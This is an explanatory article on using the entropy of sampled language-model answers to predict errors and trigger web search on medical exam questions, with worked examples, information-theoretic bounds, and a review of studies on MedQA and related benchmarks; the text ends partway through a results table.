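# Entropy of Sampled Answers as a Predictor of Language Model Error and a Guide to Search on Medical Exam Questions

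## Sampled answers, entropy and medical exam questions

Answer entropy measures how much a language model's answers vary when it answers the same question several times. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Given the same multiple-choice question ten times, it may pick option B every time, or pick B six times and other options four times. The entropy is zero when all the answers are the same and grows as they split more evenly among the options.

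Medical researchers have tried using the entropy of sampled answers to flag answers that are probably wrong and to decide when a system should look something up before answering. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, used it for the second purpose in Med-Gemini, a Google model that searches the web when its sampled answers disagree. Most of this work uses exam questions for doctors. Each question has an answer key and a short list of options, so the answers are easy to count and mark.

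### Why the same question gets different answers

At each step a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it can always take the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, and the same question then produces much the same text every time. Or it can draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. That is sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the favourite. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the temperature $T$ enters like this:

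$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Small differences of this kind grow when the model reasons in writing before it answers, a practice known as chain of thought. One different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different diagnosis. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the mutation KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named G12D, even though the instructions were identical each time.

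In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought per question at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. This method, which they called self-consistency, is also known as majority vote, although the winning answer can have less than half the votes. With Google's PaLM model, it raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its text gave a similar accuracy, 74.1%, because the weights were nearly equal. This gives some support to using answer entropy, which also relies only on counts.

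The vote works if correct reasoning tends to converge and mistakes tend to scatter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that reasons correctly only 30% of the time, where the vote still finds the right answer if the wrong answers are diverse. This condition is harder to meet on a four-option exam question than in arithmetic, because there are only three wrong options, while a wrong sum can be any number. If the right option draws 30% of the samples, the other 70% must divide so evenly that no wrong option reaches 30%. If one wrong option draws 40%, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

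So the guide's further claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples is too strong as a general rule. Results on medical questions also count against it. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) sampled 11 chains of thought per question from Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, and took a vote among their answers. Compared with ordinary prompting, voting raised accuracy by more than seven points on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, but lowered it on PubMedQA, whose questions concern research abstracts. A single chain of thought did not improve accuracy on either set.

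### From votes to entropy

A majority vote discards the margin of victory. Ten votes for B and four votes for B produce the same final answer, though the second result looks a good deal shakier. Answer entropy keeps the margin. It applies the formula that Claude Shannon introduced for information theory in 1948:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the share of samples that chose option $i$. An option with no votes adds nothing to the sum. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, so an even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit. If ten samples split 7-2-1-0 across four options, the three nonzero terms are 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, which sum to 1.16 bits.

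| Votes over four options | Share of the winning option | Answer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10-0-0-0 | 100% | 0 |
| 9-1-0-0 | 90% | 0.47 |
| 7-3-0-0 | 70% | 0.88 |
| 7-2-1-0 | 70% | 1.16 |
| 4-3-2-1 | 40% | 1.85 |

The middle column is sample consistency, the share of samples that agree with the chosen answer. Entropy usually falls as consistency rises, but the two rows at 70% have different entropies because entropy also depends on how the remaining votes are split. The maximum for four options is 2 bits, when every option gets a quarter of the votes. Ten votes can't be divided evenly among four options, so the highest entropy they can reach is 1.97 bits, from a 3-3-2-2 split. Ten options raise the maximum to 3.32 bits, and natural logarithms, which some researchers prefer, lower the four-option maximum to 1.39. A threshold of 1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number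 of options and the base of the logarithm.

Answer-token entropy applies the same formula to the probabilities the model gives each option letter as the next token, which the software records after the model reads the question once, without repeated sampling. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that produce such probabilities for every option in a single pass and generate no text. A decision took 0.34 to 0.44 seconds, whereas generative models of the same families needed a median of 4.8 to 30.3 seconds per request. The generative models scored 3 to 5 percentage points higher in accuracy averaged over the answer classes. Answer entropy requires many generated answers, so it is slower still if the samples run one after another, but it measures how much the model's answers vary after reasoning. A model may strongly favour one letter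 before it reasons and then reach three different letters in ten attempts, or it may be unsure at first and then reach the same letter every time.

Asking a model how sure it is gives a third kind of score, but so far this score has performed poorly. A reply such as "90% certain" is also generated text and need not match the spread of the sampled answers. Citing earlier medical studies, Yang and colleagues describe such statements as poorly calibrated and barely able to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Free-text answers must be grouped by meaning before votes can be counted, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" should count as the same answer. Entropy over these groups is called semantic entropy.

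### Judging an uncertainty score

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, which is how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1. Suppose a model answers five questions and gets three right and two wrong. The right answers have entropies of 0, 0 and 1.16, and the wrong ones have entropies of 0.47 and 1.85. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

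The best model in the study by Yang and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.99 on MedQA. This figure measures how well the model's probabilities separate the correct option from the other options, so it is closer to a measure of how well the model answers. It does not show how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives each of ten answers a confidence of 80% and eight are right, it is well calibrated at that level. A common summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bands of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Sample consistency can be used directly in this calculation, with seven votes out of ten treated as a confidence of 70%. Entropy is not a probability, so researchers must first use past questions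 to estimate how often answers with a given entropy, such as 1.16 bits, are right.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers. A model that gets 70% of an exam right and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every question has the same score. A model that assigns 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, even though its confidence in its wrong answers is far too high. A rule that searches whenever uncertainty passes a threshold can work with the second model but not the first, though the second model's percentages would badly mislead a doctor who read them.

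Selective prediction tests discrimination in a way that is closer to practical use. The system withholds its most uncertain answers, and the test measures accuracy on the rest. If seven of ten answers are right, and the three with the highest entropy include two of the three mistakes, withholding those three leaves six right answers out of seven and raises accuracy from 70% to 86%. Withholding three at random would leave it at 70% on average. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, withholding the less confident half of the answers on text tasks raised accuracy from 0.76–0.83 to 0.96–0.99. Those tasks ranged from exam questions to reading radiology reports, so some of the gain may come from withholding nearly all the answers on the harder tasks, which is easier than picking out likely errors within one exam.

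### MedQA and MedXpertQA

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from medical board exams and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others describe a patient at length and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next examination. For the US questions, the team randomly removed one wrong option, leaving four, so guessing would score 25% on average. Their best system scored 36.7%.

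MedQA is no longer so difficult for language models. The current models tested in *From Small to Large* (2026) scored between 67.5% and 94.7% on it, though all of them scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on MedBullets, a harder set of clinical questions. OpenAI's o1 led Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard in April 2026 with 96.52%, and the company has stopped adding new models because scores have saturated. In September, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported a score of 100% for a model called Darwin. Such high scores make it harder to test whether entropy predicts error. A model at 96.5% makes about 45 mistakes on the whole test set, so a handful of odd questions can shift an AUROC, and the AUROC for error is undefined for a model with no mistakes.

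MedXpertQA is still much harder for models than MedQA, so it leaves more room for improvement. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) selected its 4,460 questions from a pool of 37,543, which included questions from the board exams of 17 medical specialties. The text version has 2,450 test questions with ten options each. When the benchmark appeared, o1 scored 44.7% on a sample of it, and medical students and trainees preparing for their licensing exams averaged 42.6%. The best model of Yang and colleagues reached 0.99 for MedQA, but the highest value on the same measure for MedXpertQA's text questions was 0.77.

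To filter questions for MedXpertQA, Zuo and colleagues had several basic models answer each question four times, and they removed the question if any of these models was right all four times. If one of these models gave the same answer all four times to a question that remained, its answers had zero entropy but were wrong. The team later reworded the questions and added options, and newer models differ from the ones used for filtering, so the effect has surely weakened. But the filtering still left the test with fewer questions on which models agree and are right. If entropy predicts error less well on MedXpertQA than on MedQA, this filtering may be part of the reason.

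### What retrieval adds to a prompt

Retrieval means fetching documents or search results and placing them in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. It does not change the model. Jin and colleagues designed MedQA with retrieval in mind. They supplied 18 medical textbooks, and two medical experts found enough evidence in them to answer 88 of 100 sampled US questions. Their systems first selected passages and then chose an answer option. The team attributed much of the systems' failure to passage selection, which could not follow a chain from symptoms to a disease and then to, for example, the disease's genetic cause. One response to this problem is to search in rounds. The system searches, answers again with the results in its prompt, and may then search for something else.

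In one training example from Saab and colleagues, a 20-year-old woman has had heavy periods and easy bruising for years, and her PTT, a clotting test, is 43 seconds. The prompt contains an instruction, the question with its four options, and an added passage from a medical website. The passage lists von Willebrand disease, the correct answer, among the causes of a prolonged PTT and describes it as the most common inherited bleeding disorder. But it also gives two normal ranges, 30 to 40 seconds for a newer form of the test and 60 to 70 seconds for the older one, and 43 seconds is not prolonged by the second range. Even a relevant passage can mislead a model, so search can introduce errors as well as correct them.

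### Three questions for the evidence

AUROC and selective prediction can show whether answer entropy predicts error for a given model and exam, without any searches. Testing whether rounds of search raise accuracy requires comparing the same model with and without search, preferably with the same number of samples, since extra rounds may also add votes. Testing whether entropy is the right rule for deciding when to search requires comparing it with searching every time, searching equally often but at random, or using a score that needs less compute, such as answer-token entropy.

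Entropy can predict errors well without being a good trigger for search. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Of the 30 questions with high entropy, it gets 15 wrong, compared with only 5 of the other 70, so entropy predicts error well. Searching on those 30 questions corrects 5 mistakes and spoils 1 right answer, which raises the score to 84. Searching on all 100 might correct 8 mistakes and spoil 2 right answers, for a score of 86. Searching only when entropy is high therefore saves 70 searches but gives two fewer correct answers. Whether that makes entropy a good trigger depends on the price of a search and the harm of a mistake.

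## What the mathematics says about entropy and error

Answer entropy depends only on how often the model gives each answer, not on which answer is correct, so any link between entropy and error has to come from an assumption about the model. The most convenient assumption is that the correct answer follows the same distribution as the samples. For instance, across all questions where the samples split 70-20-10, the leading option would be correct on 70%, the runner-up on 20% and the third option on 10%. Under this assumption, low entropy guarantees low error, but without it, entropy guarantees nothing about error.

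### The guarantee and its limits

Take a question whose samples split 7-2-1-0 over four options. Under the assumption, the leading option has a 70% chance of being right, and no other guess does better. The majority vote is therefore wrong with probability

$$\varepsilon = 1 - p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the largest share. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, collect the inequalities that tie this error to entropy. The simplest takes one step. Entropy is a weighted average of $-\log_2 p_i$ over the options. No share is larger than $p_{\max}$, so no term in the average is smaller than $-\log_2 p_{\max}$, and neither is the average itself. Rearranging gives a ceiling on the error:

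$$\varepsilon \le 1 - 2^{-H}$$

If the entropy is zero, the error must be zero, and if the entropy is small, the error must be small too. Below 1 bit, $H/2$ is a tighter upper bound on the error than the formula above. At 0.2 bits, it limits the error to 10%, compared with 13%.

Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived at MIT in the early 1950s, supplies a floor. For $M$ options,

$$H \le h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \log_2 (M-1), \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

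The right-hand side is an upper limit on the average number of bits needed to identify the correct answer in two steps. The first step, stating whether the vote was right, takes $h(\varepsilon)$ bits on average. The second is needed only when the vote was wrong, which happens a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, and takes at most $\log_2(M-1)$ bits to identify the correct option among the other $M-1$. The entropy can therefore be high only if the error is high.

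The 7-2-1-0 split has an entropy of 1.16 bits, so the ceiling on the error is $1 - 2^{-1.16}$, or 55%. The floor comes from Fano's inequality. At an error of 20%, its right-hand side is 0.72 + 0.32 = 1.04 bits, which is less than the entropy, so the error must be higher. The two sides are equal at an error of about 23%. Entropy alone therefore places the error between 23% and 55%, and the true figure under the assumption is 30%.

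| Votes over four options | Entropy (bits) | Floor (Fano) | Error under the assumption | Ceiling, $1-2^{-H}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-0-0-0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9-1-0-0 | 0.47 | 7% | 10% | 28% |
| 7-3-0-0 | 0.88 | 16% | 30% | 46% |
| 7-2-1-0 | 1.16 | 23% | 30% | 55% |
| 4-3-2-1 | 1.85 | 54% | 60% | 72% |

These ranges are wide, and tighter bounds narrow them only a little. Sason and Verdú also give a tighter upper bound, which lowers the 55% to 51%. This is the lowest possible upper bound for this entropy, because a split of roughly 48.6%, 48.6% and 2.8% has the same entropy and an error of 51%.

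### Entropy against the share of the leading answer

The fourth column of the table depends only on the top share. The assumption that makes entropy informative therefore makes sample consistency even more informative, because the top share gives the exact error while entropy gives only a range. The two scores can also rank questions in opposite orders. A 5-5-0-0 split has an entropy of 1.00 bit and a top share of 0.5, while a 6-2-1-1 split has an entropy of 1.57 bits and a top share of 0.6. Entropy ranks the 6-2-1-1 question as more doubtful, but under the assumption its leading answer is wrong 40% of the time, against 50% for the 5-5-0-0 question. A system that searches only when entropy exceeds 1.2 bits would search on the 6-2-1-1 question but not on the 5-5-0-0 question, where an error is more likely.

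Questions with equal entropy can also differ in the leading answer's share of the votes. A 4-3-3-0 split has exactly the same entropy as a 6-2-1-1 split, but its leading answer has 40% of the votes instead of 60%.

Both scores belong to one family, the Rényi entropies, which differ in how heavily they weight the largest share. At order 0, the Rényi entropy is the logarithm of the number of options with any votes. At order 1, it is Shannon's entropy. At infinite order, it depends only on the top share and equals $\log_2(1/p_{\max})$. For the tie, all three equal 1 bit. For 6-2-1-1, they are 2, 1.57 and 0.74 bits, so this split has higher entropy than the tie at orders 0 and 1 but lower entropy at infinite order. Sason and Verdú extend Fano's inequality to the whole family and prove that the bound becomes exact as the order grows.

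Some experimental evidence also favours judging the leading answer, though it comes from general questions. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, compared uncertainty scores on six question-answering datasets, two of them multiple-choice. One score, dissimilarity, is the average difference in meaning between the answer given and ten samples. If two answers can only match or not match, this is one minus the share of samples that agree with the answer. They measured how well each score picks answers to withhold, on a scale where 0 is no better than withholding at random and 1 is perfect. With three base models, which have learned only to predict text, dissimilarity beat semantic entropy each time, for example by 0.63 to 0.40 with Google's Gemma 3 4B. When the models had been trained to follow instructions, dissimilarity's lead shrank to almost nothing for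 Llama 3.1 8B and to 0.03 for Qwen 3 8B, and semantic entropy did better for Gemma, by 0.29 to 0.21. They argue that dissimilarity has an advantage because it concerns the particular answer given, whereas entropy describes the model's uncertainty about the question as a whole.

That second quantity may still be useful for search. A query could compare the two diagnoses after a 5-5 tie, or be broader when the votes are widely scattered. This is a reason to look at the full list of votes when writing the query, but it does little to justify using entropy to predict error.

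### Dropping the assumption

If a model has learned an outdated dose and gives it in all ten samples, the entropy is zero but the answer is wrong. Entropy alone cannot determine the error, because changing the answer key while keeping the samples fixed leaves the votes and the entropy the same but can move the error anywhere from 0% to 100%. When the leading answers' share of the votes is higher than their accuracy, the error rises by the difference. For example, if leading answers with 70% of the votes are right only 55% of the time, the error is 45% instead of 30%.

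*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial theory of when the samples do follow the truth. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its leading answer across many questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would predict its training text better if it slightly lowered the leading answer's probability whenever it stood at 70%. Training favors such improvements, so a well-trained base model should have few of them left. The paper proves that the leading answer is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left. The claim that ordinary training reaches this point rests on weaker proofs and on experiments.

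To adjust its first word correctly, the model also needs a fair estimate of which answer it will eventually reach. It can plausibly have one when asked for the capital of France, but this is much less plausible for a hard problem that it solves through a long chain of thought, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet written. The theory also covers only training that scores predicted text, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred or correct answers.

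Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers per question. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many instruction-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Chain of thought could cause underconfidence instead. On school mathematics problems, a base model's leading answer was almost always right, even when only a weak plurality of samples gave it. Instruction-trained models with chain of thought were underconfident on those problems and overconfident on harder, competition-level ones.

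The tests used open-ended questions in mathematics and general knowledge, so the figures don't transfer directly to medical exams, but the warning still applies. A chatbot that reasons before answering an exam question usually combines instruction training with chain of thought, and for that combination the theory doesn't guarantee that an answer given in 70% of samples has a 70% chance of being right. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training the model to be calibrated in this way, with one reward for correct answers and another for agreement among samples that tracks correctness.

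Even without the guarantee, entropy can predict error if wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than right ones. It can discriminate between them without being calibrated. Only experiments can show whether this pattern holds for a given model and exam.

### Five or ten samples

The argument so far treats the vote shares as the model's true probabilities. In practice they are estimates from a handful of draws, and the estimates are coarse. Five votes over four options can fall into only six patterns:

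| Pattern of five votes | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 5-0-0-0 | 0 |
| 4-1-0-0 | 0.72 |
| 3-2-0-0 | 0.97 |
| 3-1-1-0 | 1.37 |
| 2-2-1-0 | 1.52 |
| 2-1-1-1 | 1.92 |

Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.7 bits would trigger exactly the same searches. Ten votes allow 23 patterns but only 22 different entropy values, because 6-2-1-1 and 4-3-3-0 have the same entropy.

Unanimity among a few samples is also limited evidence that the model answers consistently. If the model gives one answer 80% of the time, the chance that five samples all give that answer, making the entropy score zero, is $0.8^5$, or 33%. The chance falls to 11% with ten samples, and it takes 14 to bring it below 5%.

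These misses are part of a general bias. Entropy calculated from observed shares is too low on average, because small samples often omit rare answers and because chance unevenness makes the votes look more concentrated than the probabilities behind them. When samples are reasonably plentiful, the average shortfall is about

$$\frac{K-1}{2N} \text{ nats}$$

for $N$ samples and $K$ answers that the model gives with nonzero probability. One nat, the unit that comes with natural logarithms, is 1.44 bits. Four live options and ten samples give a shortfall of 0.15 nats, or 0.22 bits, and five samples double it. The formula is only approximate at such sizes. For a true split of 80-20 and five samples it predicts a shortfall of 0.14 bits. Working through all the possible outcomes gives 0.17, because the measured entropy averages 0.55 bits and the true value is 0.72.

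The shortfall in estimated entropy differs between questions, so it can change their ranking. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer and large when its answers are spread across four options, which moves uncertain questions closer to the confident ones. The shortfall also grows as the number of samples falls, so a threshold chosen with ten samples is too high for a system that draws five.

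*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias on free-text answers from five models by comparing entropy from ten samples with a reference value from 100. The mean squared error was 1.64 to 2.04 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, but at most 0.68 on HotpotQA, a set of general questions. The paper corrects the bias with a method from ecology, where surveys also miss rare species. If many answers appear only once in the sample, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet, so the method raises the entropy estimate. This correction cut the error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83.

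The remedy matters less on a four-option exam, because the possible answers are known in advance. A more accurate entropy estimate also isn't necessarily the best error detector. When McCabe and colleagues ranked methods by how well they flagged incorrect answers, two estimates of the number of distinct meanings beat all but one of the other methods that don't need access to the model's probabilities.

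### Getting more from each sample

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, treat the model's true shares as unknown and use Bayesian statistics to estimate their entropy. They start with a prior, which describes how plausible each set of shares is before any votes are counted. Each vote updates this distribution, and the score is the average entropy over the updated distribution. Under a prior that makes every division of probability among four options equally likely, five unanimous votes give a score of 1.24 bits, and ten give 0.96. The ordinary formula returns zero in both cases, although ten votes are better evidence of agreement. With so few votes, however, the prior strongly affects the score, so Ciosek and colleagues estimate part of the prior, the likely number of distinct meanings, from separate training questions.

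Their full method also uses the probability that the model assigned to each text it generated. If a single text has a probability of 0.9, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.9, so even one sample gives some information about entropy. The method can also keep sampling while its estimate is uncertain, so harder questions get more samples. To reach the same AUROC, it needed on average 59% as many samples as the standard estimator of semantic entropy.

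The advantage is largest when there are few samples. For Llama 2 on trivia questions, the Bayesian score raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.74 with two samples, but only from 0.73 to 0.76 with five. With two samples from a Mistral model on reading-comprehension questions, however, the Bayesian score reached only 0.67, while the probability of the answer alone reached 0.70. None of the four datasets was medical. Chain of thought would also remove much of the benefit, because any particular page of reasoning has a tiny probability and so gives a lower bound close to zero on the total probability of its final answer.

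Fadeeva and colleagues replace random sampling with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts in parallel and produces a list of different answers with the probability of each. Random sampling often repeats short answers. In their test, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one when the answer was only a few tokens long. Their scores weight each answer from beam search by its probability. They proved that this weighted list estimates dissimilarity more accurately than random samples do if it covers enough of the model's total probability, which for ten answers means more than 84%. Only 22.7% of trivia questions met this condition, but beam search still usually did better in practice.

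With Gemma 3 4B, beam search raised the average score of semantic entropy from 0.40 to 0.47 on the same withholding scale. The gains were smaller on the two multiple-choice datasets, from 0.41 to 0.44 and from 0.43 to 0.45. Some of the improvement may come from a change in weighting rather than from beam search itself. In the paper's formulas as printed, the version for random samples gives every group of answers equal weight, while the version for beam search weights groups by probability.

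The benefit for dissimilarity became negligible once answers reached about seven tokens, which is a severe limit for exam questions that a model answers after a long chain of thought. If the model gives only an option letter, a beam search with room for every letter lists the letters with their probabilities, and the entropy of that list is answer-token entropy. A single pass gives the same numbers with less computation.

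### Temperature

Entropy also depends on temperature, a sampling setting unrelated to the question. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) explains that the entropy of the next token falls to zero as temperature approaches zero and rises to its maximum as temperature increases without limit. At either extreme, every question gets the same score, so the score can't separate correct answers from errors. Between the extremes, temperature has a large effect on the entropy of five samples. The table extends the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, treating each token as a complete answer.

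| Temperature | Shares | True entropy (bits) | Chance that five samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94-6 | 0.32 | 74% |
| 1 | 80-20 | 0.72 | 33% |
| 2 | 67-33 | 0.92 | 14% |

If the model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct at a temperature of 1, they can't also match at 0.5, where a 20% risk of error looks like 6%. With only two possible answers and unlimited samples, lowering the temperature would spoil calibration but leave the ranking of questions intact, because it shifts every split toward the more likely answer. With five samples, the lower temperature makes the answers to many moderately doubtful questions unanimous, so those questions get the same score as ones with little risk of error. *HACK* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind in Mistral models, which gave more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at 0.5 than at 1.

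Raising the temperature also has a drawback, because it adds variation unrelated to the model's uncertainty. Experiments have found no temperature that is best everywhere. Fadeeva and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7 and adjusted the weights of the samples to compensate. On trivia questions, dissimilarity worked best at 1.0 with Gemma and at 1.2 with Llama. On a set of conversational questions, it worked best at 0.7 with Llama. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that chains of thought in which entropy falls at every step were more accurate than other chains, by 23 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0. These differences, measured on 300 questions, show no steady trend with temperature.

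A sensible response is to tune the temperature on questions with known answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) did this for a Qwen model and found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better at the tuned temperature than at the usual fixed values of 0.5 and 1.0.

The best temperature for the score may not be the best for the vote. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that higher temperatures made single answers less accurate but majority votes over many samples more accurate, often up to a temperature of about 1. With few samples, the vote did better at lower temperatures. A system that uses the same five samples both to choose an answer and to decide whether to search therefore needs a compromise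 temperature.

Answer-token entropy largely avoids the problem because common software, including OpenAI's API, typically reports token probabilities at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature it uses to generate the text.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A 5-5 split can arise for two reasons. The model may lack a fact, such as which of two enzymes a rarely used drug blocks. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and more information can reduce it. Or the question may omit something that decides the answer, such as whether the patient is pregnant, so that two options are each right under one reading. Uncertainty from ambiguity or chance in the question itself is called aleatoric, and learning more medicine doesn't remove it. The distinction matters for search because, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a missing fact calls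 for retrieval or for passing the question to someone else, whereas an ambiguous request calls for clarification. A model can't ask for clarification during an exam.

Information theory can separate the two kinds in principle. Imagine many models, each with different internal settings $\theta$ and each a plausible result of learning from the same data. For a question $x$ with answer $y$,

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

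The left-hand side is the entropy of the models' averaged answers. The first term on the right is the average of the individual models' entropies, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the models disagree, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

Two extreme cases have the same total entropy. If every model splits 50-50 between B and C, the average is also 50-50, and the total of 1 bit is entirely aleatoric. If half the models always answer B and the other half always answer C, the average is the same, but each model has zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic.

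Repeated sampling from one model can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't measure disagreement between models. With a single $\theta$ the mutual information is zero by definition, so the formula attributes all the entropy to the question, even when the real cause is a gap in the model's knowledge. In the second case the single model would answer B every time, so the answer entropy would be zero despite the epistemic uncertainty. High answer entropy can therefore reflect either kind of uncertainty or both, and low entropy doesn't rule out missing knowledge. The Bayesian estimator of Ciosek and colleagues gives a better estimate of the same combined quantity, so it doesn't remove this limitation, as they acknowledge.

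Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing collection of models. One, described by Lin and colleagues, trains lightly modified copies of a single model and compares their answers. Another rewrites the question under different interpretations. If the answers agree within each rewrite but differ between rewrites, the wording is probably the cause. A third uses the model's internal activity, which can help separate questions that nobody could answer from those that a larger model could. Each takes more work than counting votes, and Lin and colleagues caution that the division between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on which models are compared.

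If the votes stay split after search adds a relevant passage to the prompt, ambiguity becomes a more likely explanation, although the votes would also stay split if the passage didn't help answer the question.

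## Studies of prediction on multiple-choice medical questions

Exam questions come with an answer key, so researchers can check whether a model's wrong answers have higher uncertainty scores than its right ones. The results depend on which score they use, how they sample answers and which questions they include. On medical exam questions, AUROCs have ranged from about 0.5, which is chance, to about 0.9.

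### Withholding answers with Flan-PaLM

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested selective prediction on MedQA with Flan-PaLM. They sampled 41 chains of thought per question, took the majority answer and scored it by the number of samples that agreed with it, rather than by entropy. When they withheld the answers to the 45% of questions with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest was 82.5%, compared with 67.6% on all the questions.

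If that overall figure also holds for a vote over 41 samples, the 1,273 test questions divide roughly as follows:

| | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 700 | 578 | 122 |
| Withheld | 573 | 283 | 290 |
| All | 1,273 | 861 | 412 |

Withholding removes 70% of the errors but also a third of the right answers, or about one right answer for every error. Withholding the same number of answers at random would remove two right answers per error, so the score is useful. Still, a doctor using this system would get no answer to nearly half of the questions and a wrong answer to more than one in six of the others.

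Singhal and colleagues called the analysis preliminary. A score that only sorted the questions into these two groups would have an AUROC of 0.69. The full count of agreeing samples is more detailed, so its AUROC is probably somewhat higher.

### Ten open models and 1,810 questions

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) reports a much broader test that uses entropy itself. The test covered ten openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Six were general-purpose, two (DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B) were trained to reason at length, and two had extra training on biomedical text. Of the 1,810 questions, 870 came from MedQA and MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, with 145 for each of six common specialties. The other 940 covered five less common fields, such as clinical psychology and occupational therapy. Every question had four options.

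For each question, they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.6, grouped them by the option chosen and calculated the entropy of the groups. They call this semantic entropy, but it is the same as answer entropy here because every answer names an option.

They also shuffled the options before each sample, which changes what the entropy measures. Suppose a model tends to pick the first option when it can't work out the answer. If the order never changes, it gives the same answer ten times and the entropy is zero, but shuffling spreads its answers over all four options. The entropy can therefore reveal a kind of guessing that repeated sampling in a fixed order would miss.

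Testoni and Calixto compared entropy with the average probability of the tokens in a single answer, the total probability of that answer, and the confidence the model stated when shown its own answer again. Entropy did best overall, in both discrimination and calibration. In an earlier comparison they cite, which covered only diagnosis and treatment questions and a few older models, agreement among samples also beat the other scores, although its calibration was still imperfect.

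The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the single-pass scores, though, because they covered the whole written answer and not just the option letter. A model can phrase an explanation in many ways, so the full text may have a low probability even when the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. The comparison did not include answer-token entropy, which measures uncertainty only about the letter.

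The most complete figures for entropy come from a second run at a temperature of 1.0:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 76.7% | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.4% | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.2% | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.4% | 0.86 | 0.04 |
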